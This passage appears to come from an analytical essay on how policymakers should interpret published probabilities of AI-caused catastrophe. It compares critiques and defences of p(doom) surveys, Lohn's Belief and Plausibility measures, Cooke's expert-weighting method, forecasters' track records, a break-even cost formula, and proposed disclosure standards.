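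Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that forecast it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to lean towards a higher number. That incentive may affect forecasts of smaller disasters, but forecasters have a reason to go lower on extinction, because their forecasts can only be scored if it doesn't happen.

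Even a good number may not help an official who misreads it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise numbers, which policymakers then read as vague fears again.

They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates, and should choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible. They support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them, but think the questions should define their terms in ways that matter for policy. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines will match human intelligence by 2040, but thought it meant little for policy because the question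 defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

### Unreliable does not mean low

A Metaculus employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that people who reject the numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI "likely to increase x-risk", which is a claim about probability without a number. A government that does nothing about a danger is also relying on an estimate that the danger is too small, or the available measures too weak, to justify acting. Stating the estimate lets others question it and see when it changes.

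The employee's example was Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus users put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators were still ruling it out. This shows that forecasts of a single event can be useful. But that question was settled within three months, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts about geopolitics. The employee is right that officials can't avoid judging the risk, but the reply doesn't show that a survey median is better than the judgement an official could form by reading the arguments.

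A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. Doubt about a low estimate can also raise the figure that matters for a decision. If an official starts with 1% but thinks the right answer is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 3.7%.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to prove their case, so reasons for thinking the estimates too low are irrelevant. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to justify a ban, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. It is also a weak argument against measures that restrict hardly anyone, such as a duty to report serious accidents.

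Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't show. If astronomers were certain that governments would divert any dangerous asteroid, they would put the chance of an impact near zero, but governments would still need to divert asteroids. Forecasts about AI have the same problem. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth LEAP survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The panel's estimates of catastrophe presumably allow for such action, so a policymaker can't treat them as the risk if governments do nothing.

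### Scenarios, Belief and Plausibility

British officials have tried assessing the risk without numerical probabilities. In a 2023 paper on advanced AI, the UK government wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat, but that many experts thought the likelihood "very low". It described five possible versions of 2030. In one, AI agents that anyone can obtain cause accidents and help attackers. In another, called "AI disappoints", progress stalls and investors leave. The government deliberately left out futures that were mostly benign, because the scenarios were meant for testing policies rather than making predictions. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a later update, describes the original set as widely used across government.

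Scenarios can show officials that a policy would fail in one of five futures, but not whether that future deserves a tenth of the budget or a thousandth. The phrase "very low" doesn't help either, since one reader may take it to mean 2% while another takes it to mean one in a million.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more numbers. A probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. If a player has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Judging only by the sides seen, it is one in three.

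Lohn calls the first quantity Belief, the strength of the evidence for something, and the second Plausibility, which is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. An expert's view of a catastrophe then has three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). From these,

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

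For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6.

In Lohn's main example, two experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. The combined result depends on what they think about the other 85% and 80%. If they don't know, and their evidence is independent, the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80), or 32%. Plausibility is 100%, because neither has any evidence against a catastrophe.

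If the two experts instead assign all their remaining weight to no catastrophe, their agreement on catastrophe has a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's weight is on catastrophe and the other's is on no catastrophe. Dempster's rule, a standard way of combining evidence, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 3% but raises Plausibility to 32%.

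| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | either | 32% | 100% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| They are certain there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| They are certain, but an analyst thinks each is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| They are certain, but an analyst thinks each is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

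The same two opinions can therefore produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that the new quantities are as hard to estimate as probabilities. Both rules also assume that the experts are independent, but most people who publish figures on AI are not. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging.

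The questions behind the calculation are more useful than its result. Lohn wants officials to keep asking for a probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. The answers could explain some large disagreements. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started with a median estimate of 0.1% and the concerned group with 25%. Lohn shows that both could have the same Belief of 0.05% if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group thought almost nothing was known. An official who learned this would ask the sceptics for their evidence instead of averaging the two estimates.

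### How other fields use expert judgement

Engineers and earth scientists also need probabilities for events with few precedents, such as a severe reactor accident or the collapse of an ice sheet. Many of them use a method published in 1991 by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. In the expert's judgment, there is a 5% chance that the answer is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. With 20 questions, about two answers should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's ranges. Cooke scores calibration by calculating how likely the expert's misses would be if the stated probabilities were right. He multiplies this by a score for how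 narrow the ranges are, so that experts can't score well just by giving very wide ranges.

Suppose the correct answers to 20 questions fall across one expert's ranges in exactly the expected proportions, which gives a calibration score of 1. For a second expert, four answers fall above the ranges, four fall below, and the other 12 split evenly around the middle values. This gives a calibration score of about 0.006. Even if the second expert scores twice as high for narrow ranges, that expert gets only about 1% of the combined weight. Analysts usually set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to experts who fall below it.

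None of the published figures on AI extinction comes from Cooke's method. FRI could try it with LEAP, whose experts already answer questions with known deadlines. The choice of test questions would matter a great deal, because questions about mathematics scores would favor experts who understand how fast AI is advancing. Questions about how often new models disobey instructions in safety tests, or how quickly companies fix dangerous faults, would be closer to the danger itself. But no test question would resemble extinction, so the method would only partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

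Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had spent decades interviewing experts for such studies, warned in 2014 that governments should use expert judgement to supplement research, not as a cheap substitute for it. He thought they should use it only where people have knowledge that supports prediction. He recommended careful preparation and long interviews, whereas AI Impacts used a 16-minute questionnaire. He also warned against replacing numbers with words. When advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency said what probability they meant by "likely", their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

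Morgan's most relevant warning for AI is that when experts disagree about how the world works, their average may describe a world that none of them believes in. He preferred to show each expert's answer and work out the best policy under each view. FRI's sceptics and concerned participants disagreed in this way about how fast the world changes and how far to trust long theoretical arguments. By Morgan's standard, a government should see what follows from the sceptics' 0.12% and from the concerned group's 20%, rather than from a blend of the two.

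### Weighting forecasters by their record on AI

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts, and his results show what would happen if governments gave the most weight to the people who had been most accurate about AI. The table lists some of those forecasts.

| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
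| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |

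The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to expect rapid progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Company leaders did best overall. According to Todd, someone who assumed six to 18 months when they predicted six would have done pretty well.

A government that weighted forecasts by this record would trust company leaders most, AI experts next, and superforecasters least. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend nearly the opposite. They write that if anyone's estimates deserve attention, it should be the superforecasters', because past research found that people trained in forecasting predict better than subject experts. Following that advice would have given a government worse forecasts of the speed of AI since 2025.

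Todd's results don't show that governments should prefer the experts' 3% for extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%. He scored forecasts of what AI can do and earn, and in FRI's tournament short-term accuracy had no clear connection with estimates of the long-term danger. One trend also drove most of the results in the table, so they amount to far fewer than six separate tests. Forecasters can also correct their mistakes. Todd had underestimated the trend because he expected a recent acceleration to fade, and his forecasts improved after he stopped assuming that. Policymakers shouldn't permanently give less weight to superforecasters who have made the same correction.

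The record is more useful for judging timing. An official could accept the LEAP experts' view of how dangerous rapid progress would be, but take the probability of rapid progress from people who have forecast progress better. Company leaders' forecasts should be treated with more caution, since the leaders profit when investors and governments expect fast progress. Their recent accuracy makes it harder to dismiss what they say about speed as marketing, but it doesn't make them good judges of whether their own products are safe.

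### When the choice of figure matters

A government can sometimes decide on a measure without settling which pool is right. It can work out how high the risk would have to be to justify the measure's cost, then check whether any serious estimate is lower.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L, its probability without the measure is p, and the measure removes a share r of that probability. The expected benefit is p × r × L. If the measure costs C, it is worthwhile when:

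p > C / (rL)

Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the risk, so r is 10%. If it costs 0.01% of L, the break-even probability is 0.0001/0.1, or 0.1%, and if it costs 0.2% of L, the break-even probability is 2%. If a government valued the loss at $1,000 trillion, those costs would be $100 billion and $2 trillion.

| Pool | Median | Measure costing 0.01% of L | Measure costing 0.2% of L |
|---|---|---|---|
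| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | worthwhile | not worthwhile |
| Metaculus, extinction from any cause | 1% | worthwhile | not worthwhile |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 2% | worthwhile | breaks even |
| Tournament AI experts | 3% | worthwhile | worthwhile |
| AI Impacts | 5% | worthwhile | worthwhile |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 10% | worthwhile | worthwhile |
| Samotsvety and the summit guests | 25% | worthwhile | worthwhile |

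The cheaper measure passes whichever pool the government consults, so the government doesn't need to settle whether the risk is 1% or 25%, although someone who puts it at one in a million would still object. The more expensive measure passes with some pools and fails with others, so a government would have to defend its choice to people who prefer another pool. The comparison is rough because the pools were asked about different outcomes. Disempowerment, extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity wouldn't all cause the same loss.

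The result depends just as much on r, and none of these pools estimated how far a particular measure would reduce the risk. If r is 1% instead of 10%, the break-even probabilities rise to 1% and 20%. The superforecasters' figure no longer supports the cheaper measure, and only the figures from Samotsvety and the summit guests support the expensive one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, r is negative and no value of p justifies them. Research into what a measure would achieve could therefore be more useful to a government than another survey of p(doom).

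C should be the cost after subtracting the measure's other benefits. Better protection against cyberattacks, for example, would be useful even if AI could never threaten humanity. If those benefits cover the whole cost, C is zero or less and the measure is worthwhile at any p. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend these policies. Unlike their rule, the formula also supports measures that have a net cost but are still worthwhile at the superforecasters' 0.38%.

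The value of L is a moral choice as well as an economic one. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each, close to the figures US agencies use for preventing a death, gives a loss of $80,000 trillion. The $100 billion measure would then break even at a probability of about one in 80,000, and the $2 trillion measure at 0.025%, which is below every median in the table. Raising L from $1,000 trillion to $80,000 trillion lowers the break-even point by a factor of 80, which is more than the roughly 66-fold difference between the lowest and highest medians.

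Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would also prevent all future lives. As L grows without limit, C/(rL) approaches zero, so any measure that reduces the risk at all becomes worthwhile, whatever it costs. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the reward is infinite. The same reasoning can also count against delaying AI, because AI might prevent extinction by some other cause, such as a pandemic. Delay could then cause an unlimited loss too, and comparing two unlimited losses gives no answer. A government that uses the formula should choose a finite L, publish it, and show how the decision changes under other values.

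### What a published figure should disclose

An official can use a probability in this way only if its publisher says what it measures. The word "catastrophe", for example, can mean very different things. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on a survey of 272 experts who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. In that survey, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, while FRI uses the word for events that would kill over 800 million people. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the survey's results, also describes the probabilities as means under "pragmatic mitigations", so they are based on people taking some precautions.

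Narayanan and Kapoor don't want forecasters to stop publishing, but they do want each forecast to come with an explanation of the process and the evidence. They praise FRI's tournament for this and think policymakers should ignore surveys that give only combined numbers. That is too strict on AI Impacts, which has published its questions and anonymised answers, but it is a fair standard for a figure in a bill or a ministerial speech. Anyone who publishes a probability of AI catastrophe should state:

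- the exact question, with the event, the deadline and any assumptions
- when people answered
- how the organisers chose them, how many they invited and how many answered this question
- whether respondents could see other people's answers, and what they or the organisers stood to gain
- the median, the mean and the range of the middle half of the answers
- the main reasons given, with the evidence for and against the event kept separate
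- how accurate the same people have been on related questions

The range can matter more than the median. The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction by 2100, but a quarter of them said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. They would have disagreed about whether to adopt a measure that is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2%.

Much of this fits in a sentence or two. The finding in Sanders's bill could have read: "Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10–20% after allowing for others' opinions. In 2024, his own impression was above 50%." For AI Impacts' best-known figure, an official could write: "In a 2023 survey with a 15% response rate, 1,321 researchers who had published AI papers gave a median chance of 5%, and a mean of 16%, that AI will at some time cause human extinction or similarly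 permanent disempowerment."
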